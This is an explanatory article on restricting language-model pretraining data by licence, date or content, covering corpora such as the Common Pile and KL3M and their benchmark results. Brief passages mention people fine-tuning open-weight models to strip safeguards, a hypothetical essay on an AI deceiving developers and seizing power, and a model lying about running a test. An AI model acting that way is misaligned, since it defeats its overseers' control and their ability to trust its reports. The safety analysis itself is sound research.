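# Restricting pretraining data by licence, date or content as a safety strategy for language models

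## What it means to restrict training data, and what it could guarantee

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. What it learns depends on that text, so some developers try to control what a model can learn by restricting its training data. They may use only text whose owners allow its reuse, only text written before a certain year, or only text that passes a filter for dangerous content. These practices have different origins, and people can easily credit one with a benefit that another provides.

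### How developers make a language model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, a unit of text that is on average slightly shorter than an English word. When the prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. This repeats over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

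The result is a base model, which continues any text in the manner of the texts it learned from. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people or automatic checks approve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. This is the basic argument for restricting the pretraining corpus rather than intervening later.

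*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the public internet as the de facto source of pretraining data and notes that copyright protects much of what is on it. No other source offers as much text for so little effort. Developers rarely ask the writers for permission, and paying them, even at low wage rates, would cost billions of dollars by one estimate the paper cites. Ordinary data preparation removes duplicates and some harmful pages from whatever the scrapers collected. An admission rule is more deliberate, because it sets a test that a text must pass to enter the corpus.

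After training, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Most models called "open source" are open only in this sense, since their makers publish neither the training data nor the training pipeline. Publication is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples, at far lower cost than pretraining. People fine-tune models for legal drafting or minority languages, but also to remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose. Filtering users' requests doesn't prevent misuse of these models, since users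 can switch the filter off. Safety then depends on what the weights contain, so the safety interest in training data is strongest for open-weight models.

### Three admission rules and the reasons for them

A licence rule admits a text only if its legal status permits reuse. Public domain text qualifies because no copyright covers it. The copyright may have expired, the owner may have given it up, or the law may never have granted it, as with US government documents. Openly licensed text is still under copyright, but the rights holder lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, subject at most to conditions such as attribution. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not count as open.

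The motives for restricting data by licence are legal risk and consent. The European Union and Japan allow training without permission under certain restrictions, while the position in the United States is less clear, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. Rights holders have sued, and the damages could reach billions of dollars. The number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, which Kandpal and colleagues take as a sign that many owners would refuse permission if asked. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) add the risk of breach of contract, because a website's terms of use may forbid uses that copyright law would excuse. Their own rule is strict enough to exclude Wikipedia, whose licence requires attribution and requires adapted versions to carry the same licence.

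Nobody designed the licence rule as a safety measure. Bommarito and colleagues complain that the field of AI ethics has paid too much attention to openness and alignment and too little to the rights of creators. A licence records who owns a text and what they permit, not whether the text explains how to culture a virus. The Common Pile, a corpus built on such a rule, includes openly licensed biomedical papers from a US government archive, some of which a biosecurity filter would probably remove. The rule does help safety work indirectly, because developers who may lawfully publish a corpus can let outsiders search it. Lawsuits over unlicensed text, by contrast, have made companies secretive about their data, according to *The Common Pile v0.1*, the announcement by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the corpus.

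A date rule admits only text written before a chosen day, and its first purpose is clean scientific testing. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made the case in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. Researchers can use a model whose training text stops in 2019 to test forecasting methods on the years that followed, much as investors test a strategy on old prices, because the model cannot simply recall the pandemic. A model that stops in 1989 could show whether an AI system can reinvent the web or quantum computing from what people knew beforehand. Either test loses its value if the answer is in the training text. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a recent vintage model, Talkie, trained on English text from before 1931.

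The content rule filters text by subject matter, and its motive is safety. EleutherAI's article on *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the intuition that a model with no idea how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. The paper screened a pretraining corpus for biology that bears on weapons. The knowledge that developers want a model to lack is called the forget domain, and researchers often choose a harmless stand-in for it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), for example, tried to produce models ignorant of medicine. A content rule can also target a model's behaviour, for instance by excluding abusive text or stories in which AI systems turn on people.

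The alternative method is unlearning, in which developers train a model on everything and then change it so that it acts as if it had never learned certain material. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing unlearning methods and concluded that the safety case for an open-weight model cannot currently rely on them alone.

### Where the rules disagree

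This example uses three invented texts. The first is a handbook of industrial chemistry, published in the United States in 1925, with a chapter on the poison gases of the First World War. The second is a 2024 essay that describes in detail how an AI system might deceive its developers and seize power. Its author posted it under a licence that requires only attribution. The third is a cookery book from 2023, in copyright, from an ordinary publisher. In this example, the date rule admits only texts published by the end of 1930, one content rule excludes weapons knowledge, and another excludes text that shows AI systems misbehaving.

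| Text | Licence rule | Date rule | Weapons filter | AI-misconduct filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry handbook, 1925 | admits | admits | rejects | admits |
| Essay on AI takeover, 2024 | admits | rejects | admits | rejects |
| Cookery book, 2023 | rejects | rejects | admits | admits |

No two columns match. The handbook passes the licence rule because US copyright has lapsed on works from before 1 January 1931, a cutoff that Willison mentions in connection with talkie. The handbook is the text a weapons expert would most want to exclude, yet it passes both rules unrelated to safety, while the harmless cookery book fails both. A developer who applied all four tests would exclude all three texts.

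The entries also depend on choices that have little to do with the texts. If the date rule's cutoff were the end of 2024, every entry in the second column would be "admits". Public domain status varies by country, as EleutherAI points out. Where copyright lasts seventy years after the author's death, a handbook by a chemist who died in 1960 stays protected until the end of 2030.

### Five claims that a guarantee can make

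Someone who says that restricted data guarantee something about a model may have any of five claims in mind:

1. **Documents:** certain documents were not in the corpus.
2. **Information:** certain information was not in the corpus in any form.
3. **Capability:** the trained model cannot do a certain thing.
4. **Resistance to tampering:** the model still cannot do it after someone who holds the weights has trained it further in order to restore the ability.
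5. **Conduct:** the model behaves well.

The claims are ordered from the easiest to establish to the one people most want. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, because each is about a different thing.

A developer can come close to proving a claim about which documents are in the training data, because the claim concerns a list of files. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that a training dataset, unlike a trained model, works much like a database in which items can be found and deleted. An item that was absent throughout training cannot have affected the weights. The main weakness is that documents can be mislabelled. People repost works under open licences without holding the rights, which is known as licence laundering. A reprint may carry only its original date, and a classifier will miss some of the content it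 is meant to detect. Kandpal and colleagues excluded entire sources whose licence labels they distrusted, but still warn that some unwanted text may have got through.

Even if the list is right and the cookery book is absent, its recipes may still be in the corpus, copied into an openly licensed food blog or paraphrased on a forum. Public domain documents of the US government sometimes quote books that are still in copyright. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse artwork, but the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the set includes personal photographs in which the character appears. Language models can also learn from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019,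 picked up basic French although its training documents were in English, apparently from occasional French sentences inside them. Evans concedes in *Vintage Large Language Models* that restricting data by date cannot prevent all leakage of later information, since which old texts survive depends on what later generations chose to keep.

Even if a corpus does not contain the information in any form, a model may still be able to work it out, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which the training data state outright, from latent information, which a model can derive. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no document says so. Similarly, a corpus without the gas chapter of the 1925 handbook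 still holds school chemistry, toxicology and factory safety manuals, and nobody can yet say in general how much a strong model could derive from those. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats data curation as a state-of-the-art method for open-weight models, but acknowledges that researchers do not understand which types of capability it works for.

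A filtered model can also get the missing information from its prompt. The models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked the excluded biology in their weights. According to EleutherAI, they scored close to chance on questions about research abstracts without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Claims about a model's capabilities therefore have to include the conditions under which they hold, such as whether the model has a search engine.

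A poor test score also does not show that the information was absent from the training data. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that models with 1.8 billion parameters did badly on medical tests even when trained on a general web corpus that still contained its medical content. Small models fail at many tasks, so researchers can attribute a failure to filtering only by comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

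Keeping the handbook out of a corpus does not prevent tampering, because anyone with the weights and a copy of the handbook can fine-tune the model on it. Proud and Fram define resistance to tampering precisely, in their case for edits made after training. The attacker may use any attack that fits within a budget B, and the test questions are put in every format. The defence holds if the model's highest score on the forbidden subject stays at or below a threshold τ. The claim is meaningless unless B is specified, and no defence holds for every B, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The models of O'Brien and colleagues showed substantial resistance over as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. EleutherAI calls this tamper-resistance as opposed to robustness, and does not expect it to hold against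 unlimited good data. A developer can therefore claim only that tampering would require a certain amount of data and computing power. That may be enough against people who cannot easily collect the data, but it is much less reassuring against a well-funded laboratory.

Even if a model's ignorance withstood every attack within an attacker's budget, the model could still behave badly with the abilities it has. A model that knew no chemistry could lie about whether it had run a test, or write the letters for a fraud. Filtering seems to affect such tendencies differently from knowledge. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out entire domains of science can build durable safeguards into a model, while filtering aimed at simpler propensities such as toxicity does not. Post-training also shapes conduct, and it can introduce influences that the restrictions on pretraining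 data don't cover. Willison reports that talkie's makers used a 2026 Claude model to judge the answers of a model whose pretraining text ends in 1930.

A model also doesn't have to be ignorant to behave well. An assistant may have learned the handbook's entire gas chapter and still refuse every request for help with it. Training a model to refuse is a standard safeguard, but Rathi and Radford list it among those that an adversary can get around by fine-tuning.

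## How openly licensed and public domain corpora are built

Developers building a corpus under a licence rule have to find out who owns each text and what the owner allows. Licence labels on the internet are often missing or wrong, so developers spend much of their effort deciding which ones to trust. The Common Pile v0.1, published in June 2025, is a well-documented example. Kandpal and colleagues collected about eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources and released it with their collection code. Other groups have built corpora under rules that sound similar but admit very different material.

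### The licence test

Kandpal and colleagues used the Open Definition 2.1, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which licences count as open. Among the Creative Commons licences, a set of ready-made licences that authors can attach to their work, CC BY qualifies because it requires only credit to the author. CC BY-SA also qualifies, although its share-alike condition requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. Licences marked NC, which forbid commercial use, or ND, which forbid adaptation, do not qualify. For software, the team accepted licences approved by the Blue Oak Council, such as the MIT licence.

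A work can pass the test even if its author never agreed to AI training or thought about it. The team concedes this, but points out that most open licences grant their rights in all media, including those not yet invented. The licences therefore give legal consent, but they are rather weak evidence that authors accept this use.

The licence also has to cover the text itself. Dolma and FineWeb, two large corpora of web pages, carry the open licence ODC-By, but it applies only to the compilation, and the copyright in each page stays with whoever wrote it. Someone who read only the label on the download page could easily mistake either corpus for openly licensed text.

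### Choosing sources and catching false labels

Licence laundering is very hard to detect by checking texts one at a time, so Kandpal and colleagues assessed whole sources. They included a source only if they were confident that the copyright holders themselves had supplied the licence information. They therefore rejected OpenAlex, a huge catalogue of scientific papers, and YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts.

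They then picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, looking for people who publish original speech under CC BY, and transcribed over 1.1 million videos. They also downloaded about 330,000 volunteer-run wikis and removed those that seemed to contain a lot of copyrighted text reposted under an open licence without permission, such as collections of song lyrics. For academic books, they required a recognised licence statement in the opening or closing pages. They accepted a code repository with several licences only if all of them were open.

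Web pages needed the most checking. The team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pages with a Creative Commons marker. Because such a marker may apply only to one photograph on a page whose text is fully protected, they then inspected by hand the 1,000 domains that contributed the most text and kept the 537 where the licence clearly covered all the writing. Nearly half of these domains had passed the keyword search but failed the manual check, so a corpus that relies on keywords alone may include text that is not openly licensed.

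Automatic searches also miss openly licensed text because many sites show their licence as an image. Other site owners use wording that programs cannot interpret, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to a CC BY notice. The team found no reliable automatic method and often relied on human review.

Reviewers approve channels and domains without reading everything on them. Some licence records may also be out of date because owners have changed their licences since the team collected the corpus in late 2024.

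### From eight terabytes to a training set

The team filtered the collected text to make it suitable for training, but did not filter for dangerous knowledge. They removed most text in other languages, along with noisy web pages and scanned books with many misread characters. They used classifiers to remove toxic writing and pattern matching to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders.

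The team then removed duplicate documents, because repeated text harms a model's performance and makes it more likely to memorise passages. They treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words or tokens. They compared documents across all sources, so they would normally keep only one copy of a book that appeared in two libraries.

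Code shrank the most, from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26, because the team kept only well-documented or educational files in 15 programming and markup languages. The whole corpus fell from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8.

Finally, the team decided how often a model should see each source. For each of the larger sources, they trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from that source, then compared the models' test scores. The amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. The final mix includes a quarter of the text from patents, the second-largest source, and six copies of Wikipedia and of the largest collection of scientific papers. It has about a trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. At that rate, the filtered text comes to about 460 billion tokens, and the rest is repetition.

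### What open text contains and what it lacks

Adding up the paper's figures for individual sources by kind of text gives this picture:

| Kind of text | Collected (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 371 | 351 | 34% |
| Online technical discussion | 165 | 135 | 20% |
| Source code | 4,775 | 260 | 13% |
| Wikis | 528 | 71 | 10% |
| Government, court and patent documents | 1,172 | 789 | 9% |
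| Web pages and news | 261 | 58 | 9% |
| Textbooks and open-access academic books | 19 | 16 | 2% |
| Older public domain books | 244 | 137 | 2% |
| Transcribed video | 22 | 19 | under 1% |
| Datasets of questions, answers and other tasks | 7 | 3 | under 1% |

The mix contains very little news. The dedicated news collection, which comes from 20 outlets including Global Voices, Meduza and the Iranian agency Tasnim, makes up 0.04% of it even after six repetitions. Most of the older books date from before 1929, because US copyright still blocked later works, and the recent ones are textbooks and academic monographs. Commercial novels, biographies and popular history from the decades between are almost entirely missing.

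Ordinary conversation is rare too. The discussions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the software platform GitHub, and chat channels for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Most participants are trying to fix something. Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs, hobbies and sports are poorly represented, and suspect that this explains some weak results on tests of everyday common sense.

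Openly licensed scientific papers are plentiful because research funders often require open publication. The largest collection, peS2o, has about 6.3 million papers. Around 2.4 million are in medicine and 1.5 million in biology, with some counted in both. Selecting text by licence therefore tilts a corpus towards the fields that a biosecurity filter would have to examine most closely.

### KL3M and the test for breach of contract

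KL3M, released in April 2025, follows a much narrower rule. Bommarito and colleagues collected over 132 million documents from 16 sources, using a protocol with three tests. A document enters if it passes any one of them:

1. It had no copyright when it was created. This covers the work of US federal employees, as well as laws and court decisions.
2. It has since entered the public domain, because the copyright expired, the owner gave it up, or a law put it there. The team points to the 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary, which it uses instead of a recent one.
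3. It is still under copyright, but its licence or terms of use leave a model developer free enough. They must allow commercial use and adaptation, impose no share-alike condition, require attribution only where a developer can realistically give it, and contain no ban on scraping or machine learning.

The last test covers the risk of breaching a contract as well as infringing copyright. Legal scholars disagree about how far a website's terms of use bind a developer when copyright law would allow the copying, for example under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Bommarito and colleagues prefer not to rely on how that disagreement is resolved. Documents that pass either of the other tests skip the contract check, because most contractual restrictions on a text depend on someone holding copyright in it.

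The protocol excludes all share-alike text and admits CC BY text only where crediting the source is practical, as with the European Union, a single publisher of many documents. The team asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what a model developer would have to do to comply with its licence. The foundation said that a general notice to customers would not be enough, and nobody can yet trace a model's answer back to the particular articles behind it. The team left Wikipedia out, though it accepts that the foundation's interpretation is not legally definitive.

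Applied to the Common Pile, the same rule would exclude Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which are all share-alike and make up 22% of the training mix. It would probably also exclude nearly all the papers in peS2o, which makes up another 27%, because they are under CC BY and have too many authors to credit individually. The remaining text would be mostly official documents and old books.

KL3M consists mostly of official documents, though governments did not write most of the text. The team estimates that the corpus has 1.35 trillion tokens, about 72% of them from EDGAR, the database where companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Court records, patents and the EU's Official Journal supply much of the remainder. The documents cover varied subjects and include food safety material, geological surveys and a 1951 handbook for loggers. Everyday writing is even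 rarer in KL3M than in the Common Pile.

KL3M is unusually easy to audit. The team keeps each document in its original format, with a note of its legal status and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The training text links back to the originals, so an outsider who doubts a passage can look up the source document and the legal basis for including it.

Strict licensing rules still leave room for judgement. Bommarito and colleagues warn that the UK's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, but they include UK legislation under version 3.0 of that licence and class that version as compatible with CC BY.

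### How far "clean" stretches

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about two trillion tokens of public domain and openly licensed text. It covers a much wider range of languages than the Common Pile, and at least nine languages have ten billion tokens or more. The corpus combines government records, heritage books and newspapers, science, code, web text and structured data. It overlaps little with ordinary web corpora, with fewer than 2% of pages shared in a comparison with the top 1,000 domains of FineWeb. This is partly because much open material is in PDF files, which web crawlers tend to skip. The metadata include each document's year of creation, so researchers could also filter the corpus by date.

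In April 2025, Bommarito and colleagues wrote that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turned up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material, and that the project had not explained how it verified licences. The *Common Corpus* paper, which came out two months later, partly answers this. For heritage texts that lacked a guarantee from an established institution, Langlais and colleagues applied their own checks, using criteria such as the author's lifespan and the date of the work. Kandpal and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer. Much of the scientific collection comes from filtering OpenAlex by licence, and they consider OpenAlex's licence data inaccurate. They add that the corpus does not keep full licence information for every document.

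Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, started with the German part of Common Corpus and applied stricter criteria, which cut it from 112 billion usable tokens to 70 billion. The criteria covered quality as well as licensing, so the reduction cannot be attributed to mislabelled licences alone. Adding other sources brought the corpus to 154.56 billion tokens. Over 80% comes from newspapers and cultural works, most of them historical, and one newspaper collection goes back to 1671. Scientific text makes up about half a percent.

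The German team adopted the same Open Definition as the Common Pile but accepts the licences its providers supply, without an independent audit. It tries to limit the risk by using established providers such as national libraries and universities, and justifies the approach by the shortage of open German text. Because the team accepts providers' licences, 9% of the corpus comes from YouTube-Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had rejected over licence laundering. A small amount also comes from OpenAlex.

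Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) call their 211-billion-token corpus, *MixtureVitae*, "permissive-first" and sort its contents by legal risk. The safest tier contains public domain text, text under explicit open licences, and some model-written text. Another tier holds code from The Stack v1, whose makers checked licences for whole repositories and may have missed individual files under other terms. The last tier holds government material, including about 11 billion tokens from websites outside the US federal government that may have no open licence. For these, the team relies on fair use and European exceptions for text and data mining.

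Its web text comes partly from approved domains and partly from a search for licence keywords, excluding pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". The Common Pile's experience with keyword searches suggests that some protected writing got through. Nguyen and colleagues say they mitigate the risk but cannot guarantee that none remains.

Two releases from 2026 reuse these corpora. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) provides 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other pretraining corpus contains. It adds code and text in English, German and Danish from existing collections, including Common Corpus, after further checks for legal compliance. Dutch developers have a practical reason to be careful, because the makers of GEITje, an earlier Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about its training text.

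*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) applies the term "open-source" to Soofi S, a model trained on a mixture of German Commons, web crawls, machine translations, other synthetic text and a commercially licensed corpus called Genios. According to the paper, outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the mixture because the sources are publicly obtainable. This does not establish that the text is licensed for reuse. One of the sources, HPLT, is a web-based collection, and Gienapp and colleagues describe the licences of such collections as frequently unclear.

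The table compares the five main corpora. Their token counts are only roughly comparable because each team split text into tokens differently.

| Corpus | Size | Admission rule | Model-written text | What its makers publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile v0.1 | 7.6 TB collected, 1.8 TB filtered | Public domain or Open Definition licence; sources checked by hand | Excluded by rule, but speech-recognition transcripts admitted | Raw and filtered text, code, training mix |
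| KL3M | About 1.35 trillion tokens | Public domain or a lightly conditioned licence; no share-alike; contract terms checked | No separate test | Original files, extracted text, code |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Public domain or open licence, partly from third-party metadata | No machine translation, according to its makers; software corrects scanned text | Text, many of the processing tools |
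| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | Open Definition licence as supplied by the provider | Automatic transcripts and translations admitted | Text, code |
| MixtureVitae | 211 billion tokens | Open licences first, then lower-certainty code and government pages | Admitted if the model and its source text are permissively licensed | Code and list of sources; full text promised on the paper's acceptance |

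### Text whose status is disputed

Corpus builders disagree most sharply over text written by language models. Kandpal and colleagues exclude it because it is unclear whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Nguyen and colleagues accept it if both the generating model and the material it worked from are permissively licensed. They wanted it because strictly open sources contain little step-by-step reasoning or dialogue.

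MixtureVitae's rule for generated text relies on the licence of the model that wrote it, but that licence covers the model's weights, not the books and articles it learned from. The rule would exclude a protected web page but might admit a paraphrase written by a model that had trained on the page. This may be acceptable when claiming that a corpus excludes certain documents, but it is a serious gap when claiming that it excludes certain information, because generated text can include facts from sources the rule would have refused.

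A ban on model-written text is also hard to enforce. The Common Pile's task datasets include HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and an Anthropic language model. Task datasets make up only half a percent of the training mix, but HH-RLHF shows that model-written text can enter the corpus under a valid open licence.

Transcripts are a milder case. The Common Pile's video text comes from 470,000 hours of video transcribed by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which was trained on audio and transcripts gathered from the internet. If using a model trained on unlicensed material taints the result, these transcripts are tainted too. They can be defended on the grounds that the words belong to the speaker, who chose an open licence, and the model only writes them down. This defence is convincing for clear speech, but less so where the recording is poor and the model has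 to infer the words.

Corpus builders also have to decide how to repair words misread in scanned books. Langlais and colleagues developed tools to correct them. Gienapp and colleagues decided against using language models for correction, partly because of the cost and partly because a model might invent words or misinterpret historical language. Their corpus keeps more scanning errors as a result.

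Government copies of other people's work raise a different problem, which is not limited to federal reports that quote protected books. Bommarito and colleagues argue that a protected work can enter the public domain when it is included in the Federal Depository Library Program, which distributes government publications to libraries. They cite a statute that requires the libraries to make publications available "for the free use of the general public". A rights holder could answer that this phrase gives readers access without giving up any copyright. For the company reports in EDGAR, the argument is instead that securities law and the database's terms give the public sufficient rights. Those reports make up most of KL3M, the strictest of these corpora, so it depends heavily on that argument.

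Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on the government websites in MixtureVitae does little harm to any market, because governments publish such pages to inform the public and seldom sell them. They also drop pages that display a copyright notice, in case a site has reproduced somebody else's work. However, the remaining pages may still contain copyrighted work, because copyright does not require a notice.

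## What licence restrictions cost in capability

Restricting training data by licence excludes most of the web. To measure how much capability this loses, researchers would ideally train two models that differ only in their corpora and compare their test scores. They have done this with small models, but with larger ones they have mostly compared a new model with older models from other groups. This is a weaker test because those groups also used different settings and training software.

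### The same small model on different corpora

Kandpal and colleagues trained seven models of the same kind, each with 1.7 billion parameters and each on a different corpus. Every run used 28 billion tokens and identical settings. Four of the corpora were the Common Pile, KL3M, Common Corpus and the Open License Corpus (OLC), an older and smaller collection that also contains unlicensed comments from the website Hacker News. The other three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, include text regardless of its licence. The Pile mixes 22 sources, OSCAR is a lightly filtered web corpus, and FineWeb is a carefully filtered one.

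The team then gave each model seven multiple-choice tests. ARC contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA's questions are about how to carry out practical tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these four tests and the mean over all seven. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on the first three and 50% on PIQA.

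| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| OLC | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Common Pile (training mix) | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

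The means are calculated from the seven individual scores. The averages printed in the paper are one to two points higher, but the ranking of the corpora is the same.

A model trained on the Common Pile beat models trained on KL3M, OLC and Common Corpus on all seven tests and came 3.2 points behind one trained on FineWeb overall. It matched the FineWeb model on school science and led by 0.4 points on MMLU, though that lead means little because both models were barely better than guessing. Almost all of the deficit came from tests of everyday knowledge, with gaps of more than eight points on HellaSwag and more than seven on PIQA.

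KL3M and the Common Pile differed by five points, which was more than the difference between the Common Pile and FineWeb. At this scale, then, the choice of open text mattered more than the decision to use only open text. Common Corpus may have done poorly partly because the tests are in English and much of its text is not.

The Common Pile was the only corpus that deliberately included collections of questions and answers, which may have given it an advantage. When the team removed them and trained again, the mean score fell by only 0.7 points, to 38.5.

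KL3M also has its own models, but few results have been published for them. The company 273 Ventures trained them between November 2023 and March 2024 on a US-only collection of legal and government text, then donated them to the ALEA Institute, the non-profit behind the KL3M corpus. The ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model*, *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* and *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* are model cards, short descriptions published with the weights. They report perplexities but no scores on standard benchmarks. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 2 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

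The smallest model, with 170 million parameters, has a perplexity of 2.31 on legal text, 11.20 on news articles and 19.58 on Wikipedia text. The model cards list 2.00, 9.61 and 18.25 for both the 1.7-billion and 3.7-billion-parameter models. Two models of different size and design are unlikely to match to two decimal places on three datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. The claim in the cards that the models outperform many larger ones on legal text has no visible support, because the cards list no competing model's perplexity on the same text.

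In the sample outputs, the 3.7-billion-parameter model uses the legal language of its training corpus. It continues "Under this" with phrases about parties to a proceeding and the definition of an eligible entity. The ALEA Institute recommends the model as a basis for further fine-tuning, and for drafting contracts and answering basic regulatory questions.

### Comma against models of equal compute

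The larger test of the Common Pile is a pair of base models called Comma v0.1, each with 7 billion parameters. The team trained Comma-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma-2T on two trillion, going through the same mix roughly twice for the second model. Kandpal and colleagues knew of no other openly licensed models of this size and training budget, so they compared Comma with similar models trained on unlicensed text. These were Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, both from 2023, and other models from 2023 or 2024.

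The matched models for Comma-1T were Llama 1, RPJ-INCITE, StableLM, MPT and OpenLLaMA. For Comma-2T, they were Llama 2, OLMo Twin and DeepSeekLLM. The team also included Qwen3 8B, a stronger 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens. In the table, "best other" means the highest score among the matched models apart from Llama.

| Benchmark | Comma-1T | Llama 1 | Best other | Comma-2T | Llama 2 | Best other | Qwen3 8B |
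|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 74.5 |
| MMLU (exams) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 86.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
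| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.8 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 27.6 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 43.1 | 94.5 |
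| MBPP (programming) | 35.5 | 27.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| Average | 54.7 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 71.3 |

Comma-1T beats Llama 1 on seven of the eleven benchmarks and loses on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and PIQA. It outscores all five comparison models on five benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, SIQA and the two programming tests). The paper's claim that Comma-1T comes first on more than half the benchmarks holds only without StableLM and OpenLLaMA, whose results appear in an appendix.

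Comma-2T beats Llama 2 on six benchmarks (ARC-Easy, MMLU, CommonsenseQA, SIQA, HumanEval and MBPP). However, DeepSeekLLM has a better average score, and Comma-2T beats all three models it is compared with on only four benchmarks.

Some of these margins are too small to mean much. The team also trained Comma on the same corpus with a larger batch size (more text between weight updates) and with the sources in a different order. The average score barely changed across these runs, but ARC-Challenge varied by 5.6 points and BoolQ by 4.8, so Comma-1T's 0.3-point lead on BoolQ is no evidence about licences. Comma-1T's average score also rose when the team averaged the weights from ten checkpoints late in training. Before that step, the same run averaged 53.6, below three of the five models it was compared with.

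The large differences are more informative. Comma-1T is nearly 14 points behind Llama 1 on HellaSwag and more than six behind on PIQA, but its HumanEval score is almost twice as high. The programming scores count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. Source code and technical discussion make up a third of Comma's training mix, which probably explains much of its strength in programming. The small models showed the same weakness in everyday knowledge, so that weakness seems to come from the corpus rather than chance.

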